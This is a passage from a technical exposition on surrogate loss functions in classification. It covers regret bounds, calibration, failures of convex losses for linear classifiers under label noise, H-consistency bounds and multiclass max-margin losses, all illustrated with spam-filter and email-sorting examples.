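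Let T\* and U\* be the lowest target risk and the lowest surrogate risk over all functions. The first part of Bartlett and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for every nonnegative loss, every scorer s and every population,

ψ(T(s) − T\*) ≤ U(s) − U\*.

The proof works on each input x separately and then averages:

1. The target regret at x is θ(x) if the score has the wrong sign and zero otherwise. The average of these amounts over all inputs is T(s) − T\*.
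2. Since ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that ψ of an average is at most the average of ψ. And since ψ(0) = 0, inputs with the right sign add nothing to that average.
3. At an input with the wrong sign, ψ(θ(x)) ≤ ψ̃(θ(x)), and by the definition of H⁻ the surrogate regret there is at least ψ̃(θ(x)).
4. At an input with the right sign, the surrogate regret is at least zero. Averaging over all inputs therefore gives at most U(s) − U\*.

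For convex calibrated losses, ψ̃ is convex, so ψ and ψ̃ are the same. The distinction matters for some nonconvex losses, because scorers that make different kinds of mistakes can have the same average target regret.

Bartlett and colleagues give an example built from steps in which ψ̃(⅓) = 4/3 and ψ̃(1) = 3. Choosing the wrong sign everywhere in a population with θ = ⅓ gives a target regret of ⅓ and a surrogate regret of at least 4/3. But a scorer can also reach the same target regret by being wrong on a third of a population whose labels are certain. Its surrogate regret can then be as low as 3 × ⅓ = 1, which equals ψ(⅓).

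The second part of the theorem shows that this inequality is the best possible without further assumptions. If there are at least two possible inputs, then for any θ between 0 and 1 we can find a population and a scorer whose target regret is exactly θ and whose surrogate regret is as close to ψ(θ) as we like. If we replaced ψ with a function that is larger at some point, the inequality would therefore fail for some population. Particular populations can still have tighter bounds, some of them much tighter.

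### The hinge and exponential losses compared

For a convex calibrated loss, the best score on the wrong side is zero, so H⁻(η) = φ(0) and

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Both the hinge loss and the exponential loss equal 1 at zero. For the hinge loss, H((1 + θ)/2) = 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. For the exponential loss, H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)), which equals √(1 − θ²) at η = (1 + θ)/2, so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

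The target regret is at most the θ that solves ψ(θ) = r, where r is the surrogate regret. This bound is r for the hinge loss and √(2r − r²) for the exponential loss. If r = 0.02, the target regret is at most 0.02 under the hinge loss but may be as high as about 0.20 under the exponential loss.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Target regret allowed at r = 0.02 | At r = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
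| Sigmoid, 1 − tanh(m) | θ | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.141 | 0.014 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.199 | 0.020 |
| Logistic, natural log | ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)] | 0.199 | 0.020 |

When labels are noisy and scores are close to zero, a scorer can have nearly the lowest possible exponential loss and still make many avoidable errors. For example, if every email is spam with probability 0.6, a scorer that gives each one a score just below zero has an exponential loss of about 1.00. The minimum is 0.98, so the surrogate regret is only 0.02. But the scorer misclassifies 60% of emails, while the best scorer misclassifies 40%. Its hinge regret is much larger, at 0.20, because its hinge loss is about 1.00 and the minimum is 0.80.

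The table doesn't show that the hinge loss is the better choice, because the entries are worst cases and a regret of 0.02 may be much easier to reach under one loss than under another.

### Linear and square-root rates

Dividing the surrogate regret by 100 divides the limit by 100 for the hinge loss, where the relation is linear, but only by about 10 for the exponential loss, where it is a square root.

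The curvature of the loss at zero explains the difference. For scores near zero, a smooth loss satisfies

C_η(α) ≈ φ(0) + θφ′(0)α + ½φ″(0)α²

when the positive label is the more likely one. The lowest point of this parabola is θ²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below φ(0), so the surrogate regret of a score of zero shrinks like θ². For the exponential loss it is about θ²/2. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, and its average loss falls in a straight line until the score reaches 1, for a total drop of θ.

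*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) proves that every convex, piecewise-linear surrogate that is consistent for its target has a linear relation. The result also covers ranking and other tasks with a finite set of possible predictions. The paper also proves that the relation can't be better than a square root for surrogates that are locally strongly convex (curved at least as much as some parabola) and whose slope doesn't change too abruptly.

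Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) sharpen the second result for binary classification in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*. The rate is exactly a square root if a convex loss of the margin has a continuous second derivative and, at zero, a negative slope and positive curvature. They find the same rate for the usual multiclass losses, including cross-entropy, which most neural-network classifiers use. Zhong (2025) brings these results together in a doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, and calls the square-root rate universal for smooth losses.

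That description is a little too broad, because the theorem needs curvature at zero as well as smoothness. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, construct a loss that is convex, smooth and linear in its regret relation. With two classes, and with m now standing for the correct class's score minus the other's, their formula for classification reduces to

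- ln 2 + ½ − m/2 for m between −1 and 1;
- ln(1 + e^(1−m)) for m above 1;
- ln(e + e^(−m)) for m below −1.

The middle piece is a straight line, and the outer pieces continue it without a kink. The loss therefore has no curvature at zero, and the target regret is at most twice the surrogate regret. We can also recover η from the minimiser, which isn't possible with the hinge loss. For the newsletter, the minimum is at m = 1 + ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.85. So a loss with a linear rate can also be smooth and provide probability estimates.

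A worse rate doesn't always mean a worse classifier. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that with n training examples, surrogate regret often shrinks like 1/n for smooth losses but only like 1/√n for piecewise-linear ones. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples would give a surrogate regret of 0.0001 for the exponential loss and 0.01 for the hinge loss. The resulting upper bounds on target regret are much closer, at about 0.014 for the exponential loss and 0.01 for the hinge loss.

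The square root also depends on emails with nearly even odds. Suppose no email is closer to even odds than the newsletter, so θ is at least 0.4 for every email. At θ = 0.4, a wrong sign has a target regret of 0.4 and an exponential regret of at least 0.083, and the ratio of exponential regret to target regret grows with θ. The target regret is therefore at most about 4.8 times the exponential regret, so an exponential regret of 0.02 limits the target regret to less than 0.10 instead of 0.20.

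Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this for populations in which few inputs are close to even odds. The rate is then between square-root and linear. For instance, if θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the bound on target regret under the exponential loss is proportional to r^(2/3). Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, obtain the same rates from a weaker assumption, which ignores inputs with nearly even odds if the scorer already classifies them correctly.

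### Why every input needs its own score

All of this requires a scorer that can take any value at every input. In the newsletter table, a score of 1 has the right sign, but its exponential loss is 1.073, compared with 1.045 for a score of −0.1. If these were the only two scores available, minimising the exponential loss would select −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Calibration guarantees that the best score among all real numbers has the right sign, but not that the score with the lower loss in any given pair leads to the better decision.

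Limiting the range of scores is less harmful if the range is symmetric around zero. Suppose every score must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The best allowed score for the newsletter is then 0.2, which still has the right sign. But a wrong sign now has a surrogate regret of 0.060 instead of 0.083, so a given surrogate regret allows more target regret. Zhong derives relations for bounded scores that show the same effect.

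A bigger problem arises when the scores for different inputs depend on each other. The proof relies on U\* being the average of H(η(x)) over all inputs. This holds for unrestricted scorers because a single function can get arbitrarily close to the best score at every input at once, so lowering the loss on one email never requires a worse score on another.

Suppose the newsletter makes up 95% of all email, and the other 5% is a scam that is always spam. An unrestricted scorer can give the newsletter 0.42 and the scam a very high score, for an error rate of 28.5%. Now suppose the filter's features force the scam's score to be −10 times the newsletter's. A positive score α for the newsletter gives an error rate of 33.5%, and a negative one gives 66.5%. The average exponential loss is

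0.95(0.7e^(−α) + 0.3e^α) + 0.05e^(10α).

The loss has slope −0.38 + 0.50 = 0.12 at zero, so its minimum is at a negative score, about −0.02. Minimising the loss therefore selects the filter that gets 66.5% of emails wrong, even though the exponential loss is calibrated and most of the emails are the newsletter that minimising it classified correctly before.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem still holds here, because it applies to every function, but its guarantee is much weaker. U\* is 0.871, whereas no scorer with this dependence gets below about 0.999. (Mao and colleagues use the term "minimisability gap" for the difference between the lowest average in a class and the average of the lowest values at each input.) The surrogate regret therefore can't fall below about 0.128, however long training runs, and at that level ψ allows a target regret of up to 0.49.

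## Linear classifiers: a calibrated loss that picks nearly the worst scorer

Changing a linear scorer's score for one email also changes its scores for others, so calibration's guarantee no longer applies. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, by Ben-David, Loker, Srebro and Sridharan, gives a data set with a single feature where minimising the hinge loss produces a linear scorer that gets 90% of cases wrong, although another gets only 10% wrong.

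### Four groups of emails

Suppose the feature x measures how much an email reads like an advertisement, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most emails are near x = 0, where x is slightly higher for spam than for other email. The exceptions are newsletters that users asked for, at x = 1, and plainly worded scams, at x = −1. A linear scorer has the form s(x) = wx + c, with slope w and intercept c.

The data set has two parameters, the share ν of cases that are exceptions and the distance M of the ordinary cases from zero. The table uses ν = 0.1 and M = 0.05, and compares two scorers with c = 0.

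| Group | Share | x | Label | Hinge loss at w = −1 | Hinge loss at w = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scams | 5% | −1 | spam | 0 | 2 |
| Wanted newsletters | 5% | 1 | not spam | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary spam | 45% | 0.05 | spam | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Other ordinary email | 45% | −0.05 | not spam | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Average hinge loss | | | | 0.945 | 1.055 |
| Error rate | | | | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With c = 0, the average hinge loss is

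U(w) = 0.1 max(0, 1 + w) + 0.9 max(0, 1 − 0.05w).

The average loss falls until w = −1 and then rises, so its minimum is 0.945. Adding an intercept c doesn't lower this minimum. The data are symmetric, so c and −c give the same average loss, and because the loss is convex, it is smallest at c = 0.

No linear scorer has an error rate below 0.10. Only the scorer that gives every email a score of zero has an error rate above 0.90, because a zero score counts as an error by convention. The surrogate minimiser is therefore about as bad as a linear scorer can be.

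The gap at the surrogate minimiser is only 0.945 − 0.90 = 0.045, so the hinge loss describes this scorer's performance quite accurately. At the scorer with slope +1 the gap is 1.055 − 0.10 = 0.955. Inserting these numbers in the decomposition behind the gap inequality gives

T(ŝ) − T(s\*) = (0.945 − 1.055) + 0.955 − 0.045 = 0.80.

The inequality drops the bracket and allows a regret of up to 0.91. A flatter optimal scorer lowers this limit a little, because every scorer with a small positive slope also has an error rate of 0.10 and its hinge loss is closer to 1. But the gap stays above 0.90 at every optimal scorer, so the limit never falls below 0.855. The gap varies more between these scorers than the target does, so minimising this loose bound picks the wrong scorer.

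### Why a few distant emails outweigh many near ones

If w rises by a small amount d, the margin of every ordinary email rises by 0.05d, and the margin of every exceptional one falls by d. Each exceptional email therefore has as much influence on the slope as 20 ordinary ones. Ordinary emails outnumber exceptional ones by only nine to one, so the exceptional ones determine the slope's sign. But the 0–1 loss counts each email once, whatever the size of its margin, so the ordinary emails outweigh the exceptional ones under that loss.

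Nothing in this argument is special to the hinge loss. For a loss φ of the margin, the average loss is νφ(−w) + (1 − ν)φ(Mw), and its slope at w = 0 is

φ′(0) × [(1 − ν)M − ν].

A convex calibrated loss has φ′(0) < 0, so if ν is larger than (1 − ν)M, the bracket is negative and the average loss is increasing at w = 0. By convexity, the minimum is then at a negative w, where the scorer misclassifies every ordinary email. With the numbers in the table, the bracket is 0.045 − 0.10 = −0.055. The exponential loss is minimised at a slope of about −0.76, where the error rate is also 0.90.

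The surrogate minimiser's error rate can rise when the exceptions are rarer. If only 1% of emails are exceptions and M = 0.005, the best linear scorer gets 1% wrong and the minimiser of any convex calibrated loss gets 99% wrong. Ben-David and colleagues prove the general result in their Proposition 1. They show that for any convex loss and any ν > 0, there are data on which some linear scorer has an error rate of at most ν, but the surrogate minimiser has an error rate arbitrarily close to 1.

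When ν = 0, however, some linear scorer makes no errors, and minimising a convex calibrated loss also leads to zero errors.

### Guarantees that depend on a margin

Proposition 1 relies on ordinary emails being very close to the boundary. A guarantee is possible if some scorer r gets most emails right by a clear margin. Suppose that r has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of emails, and that its scores lie between −B and B. Its hinge loss is zero on the first group and at most B + 1 on the rest. So

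T(ŝ) ≤ U(ŝ) ≤ U(r) ≤ (B + 1)ν.

Ben-David and colleagues prove this for linear scorers, with inputs scaled to length at most 1. B then limits the length of the weight vector, and M = 1/B is the distance from the boundary at which the score reaches 1. The argument works for any class with bounded scores, linear or not.

The guarantee is vacuous once (B + 1)ν reaches 1, i.e. when ν ≥ M/(M + 1). For M = 0.05 this happens at ν ≈ 4.8%. The four-group data set has ν = 10%, so the guarantee is only that the error rate is at most 210%. No other convex loss would give a useful guarantee either, because every convex loss fails on the four-group construction beyond the same threshold. A single new outlier can also weaken the guarantee, because M is measured relative to the longest input and a longer one lowers it.

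Below the threshold the guarantee is useful but still allows a large regret. If ν = 1% and B = 20, it limits the error rate to 21%. A variant of the four-group data, which Ben-David and colleagues use in a proof, shows that much of this allowance is necessary:

- 1% of emails are scams at x = −1.
- 10% are wanted emails at x = −0.05.
- 89% are spam at x = 0.05.

The scorer s(x) = 20x gets only the scams wrong, which are 1% of emails, but each has a hinge loss of 21, so the average loss is 0.21. The constant scorer s(x) = 1 marks everything as spam. It gets every wanted email wrong, which is 10% of emails, but each has a hinge loss of only 2, so the average loss is 0.20. This is the minimum over all linear scorers, so training produces a filter that blocks every wanted email and makes ten times as many errors as s(x) = 20x.

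Their Theorem 4 extends this to all convex losses. For each, there are data on which its minimiser has an error rate of at least ν(B + 1)/2 or ½, whichever is smaller. Switching from the hinge loss to another convex loss can therefore at most halve the worst-case error guarantee.

It can also make the guarantee much worse. For the squared hinge loss, the paper's lower bound on the worst-case error is ν(B − 1)²/128, as long as this is below 1/8. For the exponential loss, the paper's general inequality gives ν(e^((B−1)/4) − 1)/12.8, under the same condition. (The paper prints e^B here, but this doesn't follow from the inequality.) The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss when B is large.

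Suppose B = 50 and one email in 100,000 falls short of the margin. Minimising the hinge loss then guarantees an error rate of at most about 0.05%, while minimising the exponential loss leads to an error rate of at least 12.5% on some data. The evidence against the squared hinge loss is weaker. Its lower bound has a small constant, so it exceeds the hinge loss's guarantee only when B is above about 131.

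### Random label noise

In the four-group data, the exceptions all lie where they do the most damage. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that more haphazard mistakes, like those in real data, need not cancel out. They study labels that flip independently with the same probability for every example, which is about the mildest kind of noise.

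Long and Servedio's result covers every convex potential, which they define as a convex, non-increasing loss that has a continuous slope, negative at zero, and tends to zero as the margin grows. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses behind the boosting algorithms AdaBoost, MadaBoost and LogitBoost as examples. For each such loss and each noise rate between 0 and ½, Long and Servedio construct four examples that a linear scorer classifies perfectly. After the noise is added, the surrogate minimiser gets two of the four wrong.

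There are four examples, all labelled positive, with two features each, and the scorer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One example is at (1, 0), two "penalizers" are at (γ, −γ), and a "puller" is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is small. The scorer x₁ classifies all four correctly.

With the exponential loss, γ = 0.05 and a noise rate of 10%, the average loss is lowest, at 0.839, when w₁ is about 1.27 and w₂ about 2.01. This scorer gives the example at (1, 0) a score of 1.27 and the puller 0.57, but it gives both penalizers −0.04 and so misclassifies them. Among scorers that ignore x₂, the lowest loss is 0.866.

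Without noise, w₁ could keep growing until all four margins were large. With noise, a tenth of the copies of the example at (1, 0) have the wrong label, and a large w₁ makes their loss enormous. Holding w₁ down leaves the other three examples with margins near zero, where the cheapest improvement is to raise w₂. This adds five units to the puller's score for every unit it takes from each penalizer. (Adding an intercept would rescue this particular set, since every label is positive. Replacing half of each kind of example with mirror images, with x and y both negated, removes that escape by the same symmetry as in the four-group data.)

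Long and Servedio also prove that two common forms of regularisation don't help. The classifier still gets half the examples wrong if boosting stops after any fixed number of rounds, and its error rate can come arbitrarily close to half if the total size of the weights is limited.

This doesn't contradict the results for unrestricted scorers. An unrestricted scorer can assign any value to each example, so it would give them all the same modest score, ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, and get them all right. The linear scorer must make either a few errors with large losses or many errors with small losses, and minimising a convex loss favours the many small ones.

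### Bounded noise and a loss that works

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, let each input's label flip with its own unknown probability of at most η (which no longer means the probability of a positive label). They prove that for any decreasing convex loss, there is a population whose inputs all lie at least γ from the true boundary, yet the surrogate minimiser misclassifies at least η/(8γ) or ½ of them, whichever is smaller. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.025, it misclassifies at least half of all emails.

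They contrast this with noise that is the same everywhere, for which a convex loss does work if all inputs are some distance from the boundary. The loss is −λm when the margin m is positive and −(1 − λ)m when it is negative, where λ is a number close to the noise rate. Suppose λ and the noise rate are both 0.1 and an email has a score of size k. If the sign is right, the average loss is 0.9 × (−0.1k) + 0.1 × 0.9k = 0. If the sign is wrong, it is 0.9 × 0.9k + 0.1 × (−0.1k) = 0.8k. Errors therefore add to the average loss, while emails on the right side add nothing however far they are from the boundary, so distant emails lose their extra influence.

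This loss is neither an upper bound on the 0–1 loss nor calibrated, because it is zero at m = 0 and has a kink there. In the previous section a kink at zero was a defect. But calibration requires a loss to work for every possible amount of noise at each input, which is unnecessary if the noise rate is known and uniform. (A score of zero everywhere also has zero loss, so in practice λ has to be slightly above the noise rate.)

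Diakonikolas and colleagues show that when the noise varies, the minimiser of the same loss still has an error rate of at most about η on emails whose scores are far enough from zero. Their algorithm keeps the minimiser's decisions on those emails and trains again on the rest. The combined classifier is no longer linear, and its overall error rate is at most η + ε for any chosen ε > 0. This can be well above the optimum if most emails have much less noise than η. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that no other convex loss would bring this scheme's error rate below the order of η.

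The hinge loss shows the same pattern on the four-group data. Its minimiser classifies the exceptions correctly, with scores of ±1, and ordinary emails wrongly, with scores of ±0.05. If we accepted only scores with an absolute value of at least ½ and retrained on the remaining emails, we would classify all four groups correctly.

An adversary who can replace whole examples, inputs as well as labels, can do more damage than label noise. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, show that no method based on minimising a convex proxy can keep the error rate below ε if the share of replaced examples exceeds the order of εγ. The hinge guarantee has the same form, since (B + 1)ν stays below ε only if ν is at most about εM. Long and Servedio's own algorithm, which doesn't minimise a convex loss, tolerates about √(log(1/γ)) times as many replaced examples.

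These are all worst cases, built from populations with a few tight clusters. The damage is smaller with more natural inputs but doesn't disappear. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) proves that even if the inputs follow a normal distribution, minimising a convex surrogate can't guarantee an error rate within a constant factor of the best linear scorer's. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, construct a well-behaved population on which the logistic loss leads to an error rate of the order of the square root of the optimum. Ignoring constants, this would be 10% where 1% is possible. An earlier upper bound limits the error rate to this order on suitably smooth populations, up to logarithmic factors. One further round of training with the hinge loss reduces it to the order of the optimum, again up to logarithmic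 factors.

### H-consistency bounds and minimisability gaps

The ψ-transform from the previous section compares a scorer with the best of all functions. An H-consistency bound compares it with the best scorer in a given class H. Write T_H and U_H for the lowest target risk and the lowest surrogate risk in the class. As Mao and colleagues define it, the bound has the form

T(s) − T_H + μ_T ≤ Γ(U(s) − U_H + μ_U),

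and it must hold for every scorer s in H and every population. Γ is a concave function that never decreases. The terms μ_T and μ_U are the minimisability gaps for the target and the surrogate (the lowest average loss in the class minus the average of the lowest losses at each input).

The gaps arise because the proof works on each input separately and then averages, as it does for unrestricted scorers. The averaged regrets compare each scorer with an ideal that can use a different member of H for every email. A single scorer in H may not be able to match this ideal, so the averaged regrets exceed the regrets within the class by exactly μ_T and μ_U.

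Γ is particularly simple for the hinge loss if the class can produce any score at any given input. In that case Γ(t) = t. Linear scorers with an unrestricted intercept satisfy the condition, so the bound applies to the four-group data:

- Every email there has a certain label, so at each input some linear scorer has a hinge loss of zero. No single scorer gets below 0.945 on average, so μ_U = 0.945.
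- At each input some linear scorer also has the right sign, but no single scorer gets below an error rate of 0.10, so μ_T = 0.10.

The bound then becomes

T(s) − 0.10 + 0.10 ≤ U(s) − 0.945 + 0.945,

or simply T(s) ≤ U(s). For the surrogate minimiser this is 0.90 ≤ 0.945, which is true but was already known from the upper-bound property. It allows a regret of up to 0.845, more than any linear scorer has except the one that is zero everywhere. For the exponential loss, Mao and colleagues list Γ(t) = √(2t). Its gap on these data is about 0.98, so the bound limits the error rate to 140%.

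Mao and colleagues acknowledge that driving the surrogate regret to zero can't in general drive the target regret to zero, and cite Ben-David and colleagues' work on linear models as the well-known example. The minimisability gaps remain constant however long training runs. Mao and colleagues also argue that such terms are unavoidable in any bound of this general kind if the same concave Γ has to work for populations concentrated on a single input.

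Zhong describes H-consistency bounds as "significantly stronger" than margin-based guarantees like (B + 1)ν. They are stronger in some respects, since they apply to every scorer in the class and don't require a margin. On the three-group data, the H-consistency bound limits the error rate to 20% and the margin guarantee limits it to 21%, while the actual error rate is 10%. But the margin guarantee can be used to predict the result of training if we know that one good scorer exists, whereas the H-consistency bound requires μ_U, which Zhong says "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize".

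The bound also uses less information about the class than its name suggests. Zhong finds that the hinge loss has the same Γ for linear scorers as for all functions whenever the intercept can be as large as 1. Γ depends only on which scores the class can produce at each input separately. Linear scorers fail because one slope has to serve all four groups, and this constraint appears only in the minimisability gaps.

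### Richer scorer classes

The case for these bounds is strongest when H is flexible. If H contains all functions, both gaps are zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one for unrestricted scorers. The gaps are also zero when the best scorer in H does as well as the best of all functions on both the surrogate and the target. Mao and colleagues show that the minimisability gap never exceeds the approximation error, which is the amount by which the best risk in H exceeds the best risk over all functions. The gap can be smaller than this error if H limits the size of scores.

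Adding one feature, x³, removes both gaps on the four-group data. The scorer s(x) = 20.05x − 21.05x³ gives all four groups a margin of about 1, and the lowest hinge loss falls from 0.945 to zero.

When labels have no noise, a hinge loss of zero already implies an error rate of zero, because the loss is an upper bound. H-consistency bounds are most useful when the labels are noisy and the class is flexible but not unlimited. Suppose every email is spam for either 70% or 30% of recipients, so the lowest possible hinge loss at each input is 0.60, and a neural network can reach an average of 0.62. The upper bound alone would allow an error rate of up to 62%. But the minimisability gap is only 0.02, so by the H-consistency bound, the network with the lowest hinge loss has an error rate within two percentage points of the best in its class. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) uses the same framework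 for newer losses in classification and structured prediction.

A smaller minimisability gap improves the guarantee but not necessarily the error rate. Suppose the class for the four-group data contains only constant scorers. Any constant between −1 and 1 minimises the hinge loss, at a value of 1, and any of these except zero misclassifies 50% of emails. Allowing a slope reduces the gap from 1 to 0.945 but raises the surrogate minimiser's error rate from 50% to 90%. Adding an x³ term then reduces the error rate to zero.

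Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute Long and Servedio's negative result to linear separators, not to the losses or algorithms. A richer class of classifiers does remove the failure, as Long and Servedio's explanation implies. But linear separators also succeed with the loss that Diakonikolas and colleagues describe for uniform noise, so the failure comes from combining linear separators with the losses Long and Servedio studied. Changing the loss this way requires an estimate of the noise rate, while a richer class usually requires more data.

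## Multiclass and structured max-margin losses: tight without noise, misleading with it

With two classes, minimising the hinge loss gives the best classifier if the scorer can be any function. With three or more classes, the usual extension of the hinge loss can fail even then. It is tight when every input has a single correct label, but when labels are noisy, its minimiser may give every class the same score.

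### From two folders to many

Suppose an email program sorts messages into three folders, Work, Social and Events. The scorer gives each message a score v_z for every folder z, and the program picks the folder with the highest score. If y is the correct folder, the loss proposed by Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, is

max(0, 1 − v_y + the highest score among the other folders).

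The loss is zero if the correct folder's score exceeds every other folder's by at least 1. If the program picks a wrong folder, that folder's score is at least v_y, so the loss is at least 1. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the 0–1 loss. With two folders scored s/2 and −s/2, it is the ordinary hinge loss.

Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, treat outputs with many parts, such as the parse tree of a sentence. Some wrong outputs are worse than others, so let Δ(y, z) be the cost of predicting z when y is correct. The structured hinge loss, or max-margin loss, is

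S(v, y) = max over all outputs z of [Δ(y, z) + v_z − v_y].

The predicted output is one of the candidates z, and its score is at least v_y, so S(v, y) is at least the cost of the prediction. If every error costs 1, S is the Crammer–Singer loss.

A 20-word sentence with ten possible tags per word has 10²⁰ taggings. When scores and costs add up along the sentence, dynamic programming finds the maximum without listing every tagging, which is a large part of the loss's appeal.

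Tsochantaridis and colleagues also describe a variant that multiplies the shortfall by the cost. It replaces the bracket with Δ(y, z)(1 − v_y + v_z) and is zero if all these values are negative. Like the max-margin loss, it is an upper bound. Suppose a wrong output has a cost of 10 and scores 8 below the correct one. The program is far from predicting it, but it contributes 2 to the max-margin loss and nothing to the variant.

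### Where the bound is tight

Le and Smola state the upper-bound property as a lemma. Take any reference output z₀ and any number ξ such that, for every z,

v_{z₀} − v_z ≥ Δ(y, z) − Δ(y, z₀) − ξ.

Then ξ is at least the cost of the predicted output minus the cost of z₀, because the left side is zero or negative when z is the predicted output. If z₀ is the correct output y, the smallest ξ that satisfies all the inequalities is S(v, y).

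Le and Smola add that the bound is tight if z₀ is also the predicted output and ξ is as small as possible, but these conditions aren't quite enough. If the correct folder leads by only 0.3, the program makes no error but the loss is 0.7. The loss is zero only if the correct output leads every alternative z by at least Δ(y, z).

If some scorer in the class always puts the correct output first, scaling up its scores makes the gap tend to zero, as it did for the logistic loss on perfectly separated emails. Driving the loss to its infimum then drives the error rate to zero. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, prove this for the Crammer–Singer loss and every scorer class that allows such scaling, including linear scorers and neural networks with no squashing function on their outputs.

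### An invitation with three plausible folders

Suppose 40% of recipients file an office-party invitation under Work, 30% under Social and 30% under Events. The best choice is Work, which is wrong for 60% of them. Give Work a score of a, between 0 and 1, and the other folders 0. The loss is 1 − a for recipients who want Work and 1 + a for everyone else, so the average is

0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a.

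Raising the score of the most likely folder increases the average loss, because it lowers the loss for 40% of recipients and raises it for the other 60% by the same amount per recipient. Above a = 1 the average loss rises faster, because the loss for the 40% is already zero.

No other scores give a lower average loss than equal ones. The loss for a Work recipient is at least 1 − v_Work + v_Social and at least 1 − v_Work + v_Events, so it is at least the average of the two. The loss for a Social recipient is likewise at least a weighted average of its two bounds, with weight ⅔ on the comparison with Work and ⅓ on the comparison with Events. For an Events recipient, the weights are ⅔ on Work and ⅓ on Social. When these bounds are averaged over all recipients, the scores cancel and leave 1, a value that only equal scores attain.

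The choice of folder then depends on the rule for breaking ties. If ties go to Work, the program happens to choose the best folder, but if they go to Social, it is wrong for 70% of recipients. Stopping training just short of the minimum isn't reliable either, because scores of 0, 0.01 and 0 select Social with an average loss of only 1.004. Long and Servedio use the same kind of near-tie, with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, to prove that the loss is not consistent, i.e. not calibrated.

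For a second message, which 60% of recipients file under Work and 20% under each of the others, the average loss is instead 1 − 0.2a, which falls until a = 1.

| Shares (Work, Social, Events) | Scores | T | U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0, 0, 0 (tie goes to Social) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
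| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0, 0, 0 (tie goes to Social) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

For the invitation, the regret of equal scores is 0.10. At the optimal scores 0.1, 0 and 0, the gap inequality gives an upper bound of 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. This bound approaches 0.10 as Work's lead shrinks towards zero, so the inequality is almost tight.

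For the second message, any scores that select a wrong folder have an average loss of at least 1 and an error rate of 0.80, so the gap between loss and error rate is at least 0.20. The scores 1, 0 and 0 have a gap of 0.40. Selecting a wrong folder can therefore reduce the gap by at most 0.20, which is too little to offset an error rate that is 0.40 higher. The bound is still loose at the optimum, where it is twice the error rate, as the binary hinge loss was.

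The damage can be much greater than 0.10. With shares of 49%, 49% and 2%, equal scores are again the only minimiser, and an unlucky tie-break selects a folder that is wrong for 98% of recipients instead of 51%.

We can still infer from equal scores that no folder has a majority. If leaving a message unsorted carried half the penalty of an error, the program would do best to leave it unsorted whenever every folder's share was below one half. The Crammer–Singer loss is consistent for a task of this kind. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) finds the same pattern for another convex surrogate, which is inconsistent for predicting a set of yes/no labels but consistent when the system may abstain on some of them.

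### Which tasks are safe

Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, warn that the upper-bound property is misleading here because the bound is "in general far from tight". They prove that, with more than two outputs and a symmetric cost, the max-margin loss can be consistent only if two conditions hold:

- Δ is a distance, so that going from one output to another through a third is never cheaper than going directly.
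- For any three outputs, some output z lies on a shortest route between each pair. For the first pair this means Δ(y₁, y₂) = Δ(y₁, z) + Δ(z, y₂), and similarly for the other two. The output z may be one of the three.

The 0–1 loss fails the second condition. The only outputs on a shortest route between Work and Social are those two folders, and no folder belongs to all three pairs. Star ratings pass if the loss is the absolute difference, because the middle of any three ratings lies between the other two. With squared differences they fail the first condition, since the loss between 1 and 3 is 4, but the losses from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 add up to only 2. Counting wrong tags in a sentence, a standard use of the max-margin loss, also fails if a word can have three or more tags.

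A milder condition is enough for nearly noiseless tasks. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that if Δ is a distance and one output has a probability above one half, the loss is consistent and its lowest average is exactly twice the lowest average cost. This equality fails for the invitation, where twice the lowest cost is 1.20 but equal scores give an average loss of 1.00.

Long outputs often lack such a majority. If each of 20 tags independently has a 95% chance of taking its most likely value, the most likely full tagging has a probability of only about 36%. The loss may still work in such cases, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

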